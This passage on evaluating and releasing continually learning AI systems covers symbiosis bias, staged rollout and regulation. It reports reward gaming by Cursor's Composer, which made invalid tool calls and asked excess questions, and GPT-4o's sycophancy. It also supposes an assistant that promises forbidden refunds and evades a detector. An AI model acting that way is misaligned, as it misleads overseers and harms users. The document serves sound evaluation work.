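A fixed test set goes out of date, and fresh questions vary in difficulty from month to month. The company can use both kinds of test if it scores the old and new versions on each. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) use a frozen model for a similar purpose in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They trained a credit-risk model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it every year until 2018 without updating it, alongside models that they did update. Any change in the frozen model's score had to come from the loans.

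Suppose the router company keeps its 500 questions from March as the fixed series and draws 500 held-out questions every month for the fresh series. In August it has these results:

| | March questions | July questions | August questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July version | 81% | 78% | 71% |
| August version | 80% | not tested | 75% |

If the company looked only at how each version did in its own month, it would see a fall from 78% to 75% and might blame the update. But the July version gets only 71% on the August questions. The fall of three points therefore has two parts:

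75 − 78 = (75 − 71) + (71 − 78) = 4 − 7.

The update raised the score on the August questions by four points, but switching from the March questions to the August questions lowered the score by seven. The one-point drop on the March questions may reflect a loss on older material, but a difference that small on 500 questions could easily be due to chance.

The gain of four points is measured more precisely than the loss of seven. Both versions answered the same August questions, so the company can use the paired test for the gain. The loss comes from comparing two different sets of questions, and its standard error is about 2.7 points. The company should also not treat the loss as bad luck. Some of the August questions may be hard only because they concern a new product, and the updates are meant to teach the system about new products.

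After a year, the company may want to replace the March questions. For a few months, it should test each version on both the old and the new fixed sets. If the current version gets 80% on the old set and 74% on the new one, a chart that switches from one to the other would show a false drop of six points. The best solution is to rerun the saved snapshots on the new set, so that every version has a score on it. If some snapshots are gone, the company could subtract six points from their old scores, but this assumes that the new set is six points harder for every version, which would be wrong for versions from before a new router came out.

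### Repeating the run

Even with the right questions, evaluators can learn little about a learning process by comparing two snapshots it produced. By chance, a snapshot can give different answers to the same question, and the same learning job can produce different snapshots from the same data.

Chance at the first stage can greatly affect the scores of agents that carry out long tasks. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one of her own tests, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054, and a single task accounted for the entire lead. When she then ran each configuration three times, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

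The second stage matters more for a system that keeps learning, because chance events affect everything it learns afterwards. Jarmak also describes 2,100 runs that trained the language model BERT further on small datasets, with the same settings but different random seeds. The results differed substantially, and the order of the data contributed about as much to the variation as the starting values of the new weights. Order can also affect an agent that takes notes. If the first customer with a certain fault happens to have a loose cable, the agent may write "check the cable" and never look for the more common cause.

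The company can measure this variation by running its nightly job five times from the same snapshot on the same day's conversations, with a different seed each time. Suppose the five results score 82.1%, 83.4%, 81.7%, 83.0% and 82.3% on the same questions. Their average is 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about one point, so a one-point lead for a new training setting could easily be luck. With five runs of each setting, the standard error of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.4 points.

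Jarmak considers three independent runs of each configuration a workable minimum, though they give only a rough estimate of the variation. She recommends matching sources of chance, such as seeds and data order, across the systems where possible. The company should shuffle conversations only within each day, so that the assistant never learns about the new router before its release.

If a team releases the best of the five snapshots, that snapshot's score is too high, for the same reason that the score of the best of 20 snapshots on one test set is too high.

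Repeating one night's training five times also doesn't show how far the assistant could drift over a summer. The company could start five copies from the March snapshot and train each on the logged conversations up to August, at five times the training cost. This would probably still understate the variation, because all five copies would learn from the same ratings, which customers gave to the version that was live at the time. In real use, each copy's answers would have led to different ratings, which would then have affected its later training.

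## Comparing two learning algorithms on live traffic

To compare two learning methods on the ratings their own answers receive, the router company has to try them on live customers, usually in an *A/B test*. The company randomly assigns each customer to arm A, which keeps the current learning algorithm, or arm B, which gets the new one. After a few weeks, it compares the share of problems solved in each arm. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so a difference too large to be due to chance should come from the algorithms.

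The company wants to know what would change if it moved every customer to the new algorithm. The difference between the arms measures this only if one customer's result does not depend on which arm other customers are in. Statisticians call this the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) repeats an old farming example of how it can fail. If rain washes fertiliser from a treated plot onto an untreated one, the untreated plot grows better too, and the comparison understates the fertiliser's effect.

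### How a shared log connects the two arms

Algorithms that learn during the test can affect each other through shared data. Suppose arm B's assistant suggests an unusual fix, the customer rates it highly, and a nightly job copies the conversation into a case file that both arms search. The next day, customers in arm A get the fix too. Arm A's score now includes the benefit of a fix that its own algorithm might never have produced.

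When two algorithms are compared on live traffic and each trains on data the other produced, the comparison has an error that Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Jeunen argues that shared training data is widespread in industry because a single log is simpler to run, every model gets more data, and companies often care more about improving a result than about measuring it accurately. Even models with frozen weights can influence each other if they read data that both arms keep updating, such as a case file.

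Brennan and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. User *i*'s result is

*Yᵢ* = β[*zᵢ*] + δ[*zᵢ*] *M* + Σ *wᵢⱼ* γ[*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*], summed over all users *j*.

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if user *i* has the new algorithm and 0 if she has the current one. β is an algorithm's basic performance, *M* is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is how much each available item helps it. The weight *wᵢⱼ* increases with how much user *j*'s data affects what user *i* gets, which depends on how similar the two users are. γ[*a*, *b*] is the value to algorithm *a* of data that algorithm *b* produced.

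Suppose the weights add up to 1 for every user, and each kind of data is equally useful to both algorithms. Data from the current algorithm adds 5 points to performance and data from the new one adds 2, perhaps because the new one tries fewer things. A full launch would replace the current algorithm's data with the new one's and lower performance by 3 points. But in a test with equal arms, both algorithms train on the same mixture, which adds 3.5 points to each. The difference between the arms does not include the loss, so the test overrates the new algorithm by 3 points.

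There is some evidence of this effect from a recommender system with millions of users. The experimenters randomly assigned whole countries to either the current algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. People in the control countries also consumed more recent content, although their algorithm had not changed. The increase was larger in control countries whose users had similar tastes to those in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues think that the shared system learned which new items were good from clicks in the treated countries, then recommended those items to similar users elsewhere.

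Randomising by country makes it less likely that people heard about the content from friends in the other arm. But the analysis compares each country before and during the experiment, and countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not fully rigorous.

### A test that picks the wrong winner

Symbiosis bias can do more than change the size of a difference. Suppose the assistant can respond to slow wifi by suggesting a restart, which solves 50% of cases, or a change of radio channel, which solves 60%. It has to learn these rates from experience. A *greedy* algorithm always suggests the fix that has worked best so far. If the first few channel changes fail, it stops suggesting them and never collects the data that would show they work better. If this happens in 30% of runs, the algorithm's average success rate is 0.7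 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.57.

An *exploring* algorithm suggests the fix that looks better so far 90% of the time and picks one of the two at random the other 10%. It soon learns that channel changes are better, and from then on its success rate is 0.9 × .60 + 0.1 × .55 = .595. If the company has to choose one algorithm for everybody, it should choose this one.

When both arms of an A/B test share a log, the greedy algorithm learns from the other arm's exploration, so it finds the better fix without giving customers in its own arm random suggestions.

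| | Running alone | Sharing data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | .570 | .600 |
| Exploring algorithm | .595 | .595 |

The greedy algorithm appears to be half a percentage point ahead when it is really 2.5 points behind. A larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. With about 150,000 customers in each arm, the greedy algorithm's apparent lead would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

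The mistake might not show up right after launch either, because the greedy algorithm would still have the shared data about restarts and channel changes. Problems would start when engineers added a third fix, since nothing would make the assistant try it often enough.

Jeunen found the same reversal in a simulation with 11 items to recommend, with click probabilities ranging from 5% to 15%. With pooled data, greedy algorithms did much better than two of the exploring ones. With separate data, an exploring algorithm called Thompson sampling came first. Another, which mostly acts greedily but sometimes picks at random, rose from last place to second.

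### When sharing data reverses the result

A company may not need to know exactly how much better an algorithm is, as long as the test picks the right one. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, a paper they revised in 2026, work out when it does. In their model, an algorithm picks one of several options for each user, sees the reward, and learns from it. They measure performance by *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If the best option pays μ\* on average and the algorithm receives rewards *Yₜ* from *T* users, its regret is

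*T*μ\* − Σ *Yₜ*, summed over all *T* users.

In the wifi example, the greedy algorithm running alone loses .03 per customer on average, so its expected regret after 10,000 customers is 300 unsolved cases, compared with 50 for the exploring algorithm.

The exploring algorithms in the theorems have a setting α between 0 and 1. One of them, ε-greedy, picks an option at random with a probability proportional to 1/*n*^(1−α), where *n* is the number of results seen so far. With α = 0, it quickly reduces its exploration, and its regret when it runs alone grows like log *T*, the best possible rate. With a higher α, it explores too much and its regret grows like *T*^α. Another, UCB, favours options it has rarely tried and has the same growth rates. The greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to *T* because it can get stuck on a bad option forever.

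Li and colleagues then prove what happens when two algorithms share data equally:

- If a greedy algorithm shares data with one of these exploring algorithms, its expected regret stays below a constant, however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret still grows at least as fast as log *T* or *T*^α. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better, although for any α below 1 it is worse in the long run when each runs alone.
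- If two exploring algorithms with different values of α share data, the one with the higher α has the higher regret, just as it would alone. The test picks the right winner.

They conclude from these results that, in general, the comparison keeps the right sign if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, and reverses if it is worse because it explores too little. This is because an algorithm that explores too little can learn from the other's exploration through the shared data, but sharing data does not stop an algorithm from exploring too much.

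The proofs cover only certain types of algorithm, and assume that all users have the same preferences and the options never change. The rule is still useful, because engineers often know whether a proposed change will make a system explore more or less. If the version that explores less wins a test with shared data, they should be suspicious of the result.

### The ramp-up check

Engineers who do not know how much their algorithms explore can look for a warning sign during a *ramp-up*, when a company gives the new algorithm a growing share of users. If the new algorithm appears better, the average result over all users should rise as its share grows. Li and colleagues propose treating a fall in this average as a sign that the test may have picked the wrong winner.

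In the wifi example, the overall success rate is 59.55% when the greedy algorithm serves 10% of customers, 59.75% at 50% and 59.95% at 90%. When it serves everybody, it can no longer learn from the other algorithm's exploration, and the rate falls to 57%.

The warning, a fall in the average, can come very late. In a simulation with a greedy algorithm and UCB, it appeared only when the greedy algorithm served about 96% of the 200 users in each run, leaving about eight for UCB. On a service with 10,000 customers a day, even 1% would provide a lot of exploration, so the average might not fall until the exploring algorithm served only a tiny share of customers.

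In the paper's model, every stage of the ramp-up starts with an empty log. A live service normally keeps its log, so in the last stage the greedy algorithm would still benefit from data the other algorithm collected in earlier stages. To avoid this, the company would have to start each stage from the same snapshot and the same data. It would also have to rule out drift, since harder questions in the last week could also lower the average.

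### Giving each algorithm its own data

The most direct way to prevent symbiosis bias is a *data-diverted* test, in which each algorithm trains only on data from its own arm. The router company would need two sets of weights, two case files and two nightly jobs. Li and colleagues point out that large recommenders would also need separate counts of likes and separate neural networks for analysing images and text, which becomes impractical when a company runs many tests at once.

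Each algorithm also has less to learn from, which is a particular problem if the arms differ in size. If the new algorithm gets 5% of customers, it trains on a nineteenth as much data as the current one and may lose for that reason alone.

Separate data can also make the results much noisier. In the wifi example, the greedy algorithm does worse on average when it has its own log, but 70% of the time it settles on the better fix. In those cases, a single test would show it ahead, by .600 to .595. The company would have to repeat the test several times, for example by dividing each arm into ten groups with a log each, which would leave each copy with even less data.

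The usual margin of error does not reveal this problem because it reflects chance differences between users but not chance differences in what the algorithms learn. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2024) simulated a video service that compared two ranking formulas, with 1.28 million users in each test. The table shows the results for the percentage of recommended videos that are short. Errors and spreads are in percentage points, and the spread is the standard deviation over 100 repeated tests. The last column comes from *A/A tests*, in which both arms run the same algorithm and a false alarm should occur 5% of the time.

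| Training during the test | Average error, 50% of users treated | Average error, 20% treated | Spread, 50% treated | False alarms in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | +1.8 | +1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | −1.9 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted shared data | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | +1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |

When the arms were equal in size, separate data removed most of the average error but made individual tests unreliable. When only 20% of users got the new formula, the average error was as large as with shared data, but in the opposite direction. On the other two measures, finishing rate and viewing time, separate data still caused false alarms in 60% and 65% of the A/A tests.

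A company can avoid unequal arms by adding a third group. It might give 5% of users the current algorithm with its own log, give another 5% the new algorithm with its own log, and leave the other 90% on the current algorithm outside the comparison. The two algorithms being compared then learn from about the same amount of data. But the test only measures which one learns better from 5% of the data, and an algorithm that learns quickly from a few examples may not be the best one for the whole stream.

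### Dividing users and items

In a *cluster-randomised* test, the company groups similar users into clusters and assigns everyone in a cluster to the same arm, as in the experiment with countries. Both algorithms can still train on all the data. The bias is small if data from one cluster barely affects what people in other clusters get. The router company could cluster customers by router model, because a fix for one model seldom helps with another.

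This approach reduces precision. Brennan and colleagues estimate that assigning *C* clusters instead of *N* individual users increases the standard error by a factor of about √(*N*/*C*), or 10 for 10,000 customers in 100 clusters. This estimate is close to a worst case because it assumes that all customers in a cluster give the same result. Even so, a company with eight router models has only eight units to randomise, and one popular model could determine the result.

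In a *user-corpus co-diverted* test, the company divides both the users and the items between the arms. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed this design in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* to study how a large short-video service benefits from showing people new and little-known videos. For example, each arm might get 5% of the users and 5% of the videos, with no overlap between the arms. The proportions have to match, because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would hardly change how often anyone saw a particular video. All videos from one creator go into the same arm.

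With exploration, 119% more videos received over 100 positive reactions within a week, not counting reactions from the period when the system was deliberately promoting them. An ordinary A/B test would have missed this benefit because both arms would have had access to the newly discovered videos.

The main drawback is that users see only a small part of the catalogue. The comparison is also biased if one algorithm benefits more from a large catalogue than the other. The design suits a service with millions of interchangeable items, but a support assistant can't withhold 95% of known fixes from a customer with a broken router.

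In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, separating the data, clustering and co-diversion all had less error than an ordinary test. With one set of strongly clustered tastes, co-diversion worked best and clustering worst, but the order depended on the pair of algorithms and on how clustered the tastes were. Clustering, however, added no new error from smaller training sets.

### Weighting the shared data

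Si proposes keeping the shared log but weighting each example differently for each algorithm. A separate model estimates the probability *g* that an example came from the treatment arm. If a share *p* of users is in that arm, the example gets a weight of *g*/*p* in training the treatment model and (1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*) in training the control model. Like the inverse-probability weights for warranty claims, these weights make one set of data resemble another.

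Suppose long videos make up 60% of recommendations in the treatment arm and 40% in the control arm, and the arms are the same size. A long video in the shared log has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment arm. It gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the treatment model and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the control model. Short videos get the reverse weights. Half of the videos in the log are long, but after weighting they count for 60% of the treatment model's training data, the same share as if that model had trained only on its own arm's log.

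If the two algorithms recommend the same things, every weight is 1 and both can use all the data. This explains why weighting gave much steadier results in the simulation than keeping the data separate. Weighting still produced false alarms in 9% to 45% of the A/A tests, depending on the measure. It also requires the company to train two models plus a third to estimate the weights.

A newer method removes the examples on which the two models disagree most. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) presents it for automated advertising auctions, where a model chooses an advertisement and a price to bid. A simulation compared each trained model with a reference model that had served all users alone. The trained model came closer to the reference than it did with either shared or separate data when the method kept only the roughly 20% of the other model's examples on which both would have picked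 the same advertisement.

They also ran a live test, which is rare in this field. The average cost per click, in the local currency, was 19.6 for the reference model, 9.7 and 10.7 for the models with shared and separate data, and 20.0 and 24.9 for two filtered versions. These figures suggest that filtering helped, but the test covered one advertiser for three days and the margins of error overlap. The 95% range for one filtered version runs from 10.8 to 131.5.

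### Switching the whole service back and forth

In a *switchback* test, the company runs one algorithm for all users, then the other, and keeps alternating. The effects of one algorithm can last into the next period. For example, a customer might get advice from one algorithm on Monday and follow it on Tuesday, when the other is running. Demand also changes over time, so a holiday could favour whichever algorithm is running that day.

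When systems learn, effects can also carry over through the log. If Tuesday's algorithm trains on Monday's conversations, the two are sharing data again. To prevent this, the company has to save a separate state for each algorithm, restore the right one at every switch, and train it only on data from its own periods. Switching also exposes every customer to an algorithm that may be bad. Brennan and colleagues rejected the design for services like the one in their field experiment because it needs a lot of traffic for short periods.

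The best design for small traffic depends on whether the whole service is small or only the share of users in the test. A large service that wants to try a new algorithm on a few users can use two small arms of equal size with separate logs, since even 5% of ten million users provide plenty of data. The router company's whole service is small, so separate logs would leave each assistant with too little data to learn from, and there are too few router models for a precise clustered test. Weighted training looks like its best option, because it wastes little data and had a low average error with unequal arms. But the evidence for weighted training comes from simulations, so the company should first run several A/A tests and use the spread of their results as its margin of error. If both algorithms already explore enough, an ordinary test with shared data may be enough to pick the better one.

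### When users adapt, and when the learner is a language model

With any of these designs, a short test cannot show how people respond to an algorithm over time. Su and colleagues hid a random part of the video catalogue from one group of users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell compared with a control group, and the loss grew over time, so a one-week test would have underestimated the harm.

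A short test can also underrate a good algorithm. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail design at the games company Roblox. A/B tests before launch found no clear effect, but the company measured an improvement afterwards. One likely reason is that creators adapted their thumbnails to the new design only once it was widely visible. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other things may have changed after the launches. They recommend a stage with half of all users on each version, to see whether the effect grows as more people get the new one.

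Most of this evidence comes from recommender systems, but a language model that learns from pooled feedback could have the same problem. None of these studies measured symbiosis bias in a language model, and Li and colleagues mention such models only as future work. The risk probably depends on what users share. If each user has a private memory and the weights are frozen, one user's conversations can't change another's answers. Shared weights or a shared case file let data from one arm affect the other, especially if a company updates the weights as often as Cursor does. Clusters may reduce the bias less in a language model than in a recommender, because training on one topic can change the model's answers on others.

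The difficulty with slow effects carries over more clearly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) studies a deployed language model whose users can react to an answer with "Love". It reports that in A/B tests of ten versions, the scores of a model trained to predict these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the reaction rate. The paper warns that slower signals, such as whether people keep using the product, can be much harder to predict. A two-week test at the router company could show more "helpful" clicks for an assistant that customers stop trusting by the autumn.

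## Deciding whether an update may go live

An A/B test can show that a new version is worse, but only after some customers have used it. Companies therefore usually release software in stages. They test a copy that no customer uses, then release the new version to a few customers, then to all of them, and stop if the results are bad. This is harder for a system that keeps learning, because the next version is ready before the last one has passed through every stage.

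### From a saved copy to every customer

Suppose the router company's nightly job finishes at 2 a.m., four hours before the new version goes live. The company can use that time to run *offline checks* on a snapshot. It compares the snapshot's answers to the held-out questions with those of last night's version, the launch version and the best version so far, which guards against bio-creep. Offline checks can catch lost knowledge, a drop in performance for one group such as owners of the oldest router, and any bad behaviour that somebody has written a test for.

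The company should decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept, and release the update only if the margin of error rules out a larger one. The update that repaired 40 of 1,000 answers and broke 30 had a 95% range from 6 fewer right answers to 26 more. If the company accepts a loss of up to 10 right answers, that update passes, even though nobody has shown that it is an improvement. It isn't enough to find no significant loss, because a test with few questions rarely detects one. For a short list of serious faults, such as telling a customer to open a plugged-in power supply, a single confirmed case should stop the release.

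In *shadow running*, the new version receives a copy of every live question, but customers see only the old version's answers. This catches crashes, slow replies and failures on kinds of question missing from the test set. It also reveals shifts in behaviour, for example if the new version mentions refunds in 15% of its answers and the old one in 9%. The company should stop the release if nobody can explain a shift that is larger than the difference between two reruns of the same nightly job. Shadow running can't show how customers would react to the new answers. It is also a fair test only for the first message of each conversation, because later messages respond to the old version's answers.

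Next, the company gives the new version a *small share of traffic*, perhaps 5% of customers chosen at random, and checks whether those customers solve their problems, complain or call back. With 500 customers a day in each group, one day's comparison has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is enough to detect only a very large drop, so the stage has to last several days. The company should end it early if complaints clearly rise or a serious fault appears. If both versions keep training during the stage, symbiosis bias can distort the comparison.

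*Gradual release* gives the update to more customers in steps, for example to 25%, 50% and then 100%. Larger groups expose rare faults. A fault that affects one customer in a thousand has a 99% chance of appearing at least once among 5,000 customers. Other problems occur only at scale. Servers may overload, for example, or replacement routers may run short because the assistant offers them too freely. If either kind of problem appears, engineers should find the cause before increasing the share further. After the release, *monitoring* continues the comparisons, and a *rollback* restores an earlier version if the results turn bad.

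If shadow running takes a day and the two live stages take three days each, an update needs a week, during which the nightly job produces seven more. The company could release only one version a week. Alternatively, it could release a version every night after offline checks alone and keep a small random group of customers on a *reference version* that has passed every stage. Comparing that group with everybody else shows whether the nightly versions are getting worse. This finds a decline later than staged release would, after most customers have used the worse versions.

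### Cursor's five-hour cycle

At Cursor, even a nightly schedule would be slow. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company updates Composer, its coding model, from live use:

1. Software in the code editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. A training job adjusts the model's weights so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
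4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including one called CursorBench, and Cursor looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

The cycle takes about five hours. It is this short partly so that each version trains on conversations that it or a very similar version produced. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older model's conversations would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A week of staged release would give users better-tested versions, but it could make the training worse.

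Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures resemble the user responses that Composer trains on, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than a measure not used in training.

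The reward twice favoured behaviour that did not help users. The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

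In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

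The share of edits that users keep can rise even as Composer makes fewer useful edits. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and Composer edits code for all of them. Users keep 54 of the easy edits and 20 of the risky ones, or 74% overall. If Composer asks a question instead of editing in 30 of the risky cases, users still keep 54 easy edits but only 5 of the 10 risky ones. The share kept rises to 84%, although users get 59 useful edits instead of 74. A release check should therefore include the number of edits as well as the share kept.

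### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, went through a longer review but still failed after release, as OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

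OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account, published within a week of the rollback, does not measure how much each change contributed.

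Before the release, OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

- Offline tests of abilities, personality and general usefulness looked good.
- Safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, which was not the problem here.
- Experts talked with the model, and some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy.
- A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version.

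No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the doubts of a few testers, and approved the update.

Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then decided to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned a trial phase with volunteer users.

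### Why the reward can't be the only test

In both cases, training raised a measure in a way the designers had not intended. Checking the same measure again can't reveal this, because the unintended behaviour raises it there too. OpenAI's A/B tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so OpenAI had trained the update on one of the measures it later used to approve it.

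Suppose a new version of the support assistant gets these results in a live test:

| Measure | Last night's version | New version | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated "helpful" | 62% | 66% | Yes |
| Answers that staff judge correct | 78% | 77% | No |
| Answers promising a forbidden refund | 4% | 7% | No |
| Customers who call again within a week | 18% | 20% | No |

If the company looked only at the ratings, it would release this version. The other measures suggest that customers like the answers because they promise money. If engineers then use an automatic detector to train the assistant not to promise forbidden refunds, the detector is no longer an independent check, because the assistant might learn to promise them in words the detector misses. Staff would need to read a sample of answers and keep their verdicts out of the training data.

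In response to this worry, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters. Real users in its A/B test liked the sycophantic version, and OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Users may give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer that leads them to a bad decision a month later, and the rating never reflects that decision.

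The reply is still partly right, because real use exposed the problem within days after offline tests had missed it. But people at OpenAI had to notice it, since the thumbs ratings had helped cause it. Similarly, Cursor's reward favoured asking too many clarifying questions, and Cursor caught the problem by monitoring the editing rate. Cursor is probably in a better position than OpenAI was, because code that doesn't work usually causes visible trouble soon, whereas flattery has no comparable test. Composer also gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

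Hands-on testing is difficult to fit into a short update cycle. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so experts could spend time with each one. Nobody can do that for a model that changes several times a day. A practical compromise is for experts to compare the live version with the reference version once a week, without knowing which is which, and for further updates to stop if they object.

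### Checking every day without constant false alarms

Frequent checks let a company find problems sooner, but ordinary statistical tests are not designed for repeated checks. Suppose the router company compares the live version with the reference version every day, and the two are equally good. At the usual 5% significance level, each comparison has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If each day's test uses only that day's customers, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Over a year, the company should expect about 18 false alarms.

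Testing all the data so far, instead of each day's separately, reduces the risk of a false alarm because successive results overlap, but the risk still reaches about 19% after 10 daily checks and 25% after 20. Repeated checks can also make an update look like an improvement when it isn't. *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017) warns that watching results as they arrive and stopping early because of them strongly biases which experiments look significant. A company that releases each update on the first day its lead is significant will release many that make no difference.

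In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Koomen and colleagues (2022) call ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when people monitor a test continuously and decide when to stop. An *always-valid* test keeps its false-alarm rate below the chosen level no matter how often people check the results or when they stop.

One common design keeps a running score, Λ. Let *D* be the difference in success rates so far, *V* the square of its standard error, and τ roughly the size of difference the company wants to detect. Then

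Λ = √(*V* / (*V* + τ²)) × exp(*D*²τ² / (2*V*(*V* + τ²))).

With no data, Λ is 1. If the versions are equally good, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. The gambler's average wealth stays at 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company raises an alarm when Λ reaches 20, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks every hour for years.

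The always-valid test takes longer to detect a difference than an ordinary test does. Suppose each group has 500 customers a day and a success rate of about 78%. After ten days, the standard error of the difference is 0.83 percentage points. An ordinary test planned for that day alone would raise an alarm at a difference of 1.6 points, while the always-valid test, with τ set to 2 points, needs 2.5. If the company decides in advance to check only on days 10 and 20, a test designed for that schedule can detect smaller differences than the always-valid test can.

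Always-valid tests suit a system with no final version. Spotify's *Always Valid Inference*, which describes the company's experiment software, recommends them for experiments that run indefinitely to detect regressions as early as possible. Comparing the live system with the reference group is such an experiment, although the live system changes every night.

After six months without a difference, however, a sudden drop has to outweigh a large amount of old data before Λ rises. The company can avoid this by restarting the test every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level could have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 250 limits the risk to 0.4% each month and less than 5% over the year. A company that watches several measures has to divide its allowed risk of a false alarm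 among them in the same way.

### Rolling back a system that has learned from its mistakes

If the router company discovers that its assistant is promising refunds to nearly everyone who complains, it has to restore a complete snapshot of the system, not just the old weights. The case file may contain conversations with forbidden promises, which the assistant would use as examples for new answers even with its old weights.

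The company also has to pause the nightly training job. The bad version's conversations are still in the log, and many have good ratings because customers liked the promises of refunds. If the job trains on them, the assistant will start making those promises again within days. The company should mark every conversation with the version that produced it, so that it can exclude all of the bad version's conversations from training. If the assistant keeps a memory for each customer, staff also have to correct the notes that version wrote. Some customers will still write back on Saturday to claim their refunds.

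The right version to restore may be much older than Thursday's. If forbidden promises have become slightly more common every night since early August, Thursday's version is almost as bad as Friday's. The company can find out when the increase began by testing saved snapshots from different weeks on the same questions.

Restoring an old snapshot also restores its old knowledge. A snapshot from April would still quote the 30-day returns period. The company should choose its fallback version before it needs one, and run that version on current questions every week to check that it is still safe to use.

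### What regulators require

The router company can set these release rules for itself. For medical devices, and for some other uses of AI in the EU, the law restricts what a provider may change after approval.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale, and some later changes need a new application. A manufacturer can use a *predetermined change control plan* to get planned changes authorised together with the device. Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer doesn't need another application for each change the plan describes. The guidance does not bind manufacturers or the agency.

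A plan has three parts, which FDA's 2024 version of the guidance sets out in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and deliver the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

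The protocol is in effect a release procedure that the manufacturer writes before it knows how any update will perform. For example, a plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow retraining on photographs from new cameras, as long as each version finds at least 90% of the cancers in a held-out set. The manufacturer could not lower that minimum to 88% to release an update that fell short, even if the update was attractive in other ways. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

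Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. The study looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans.

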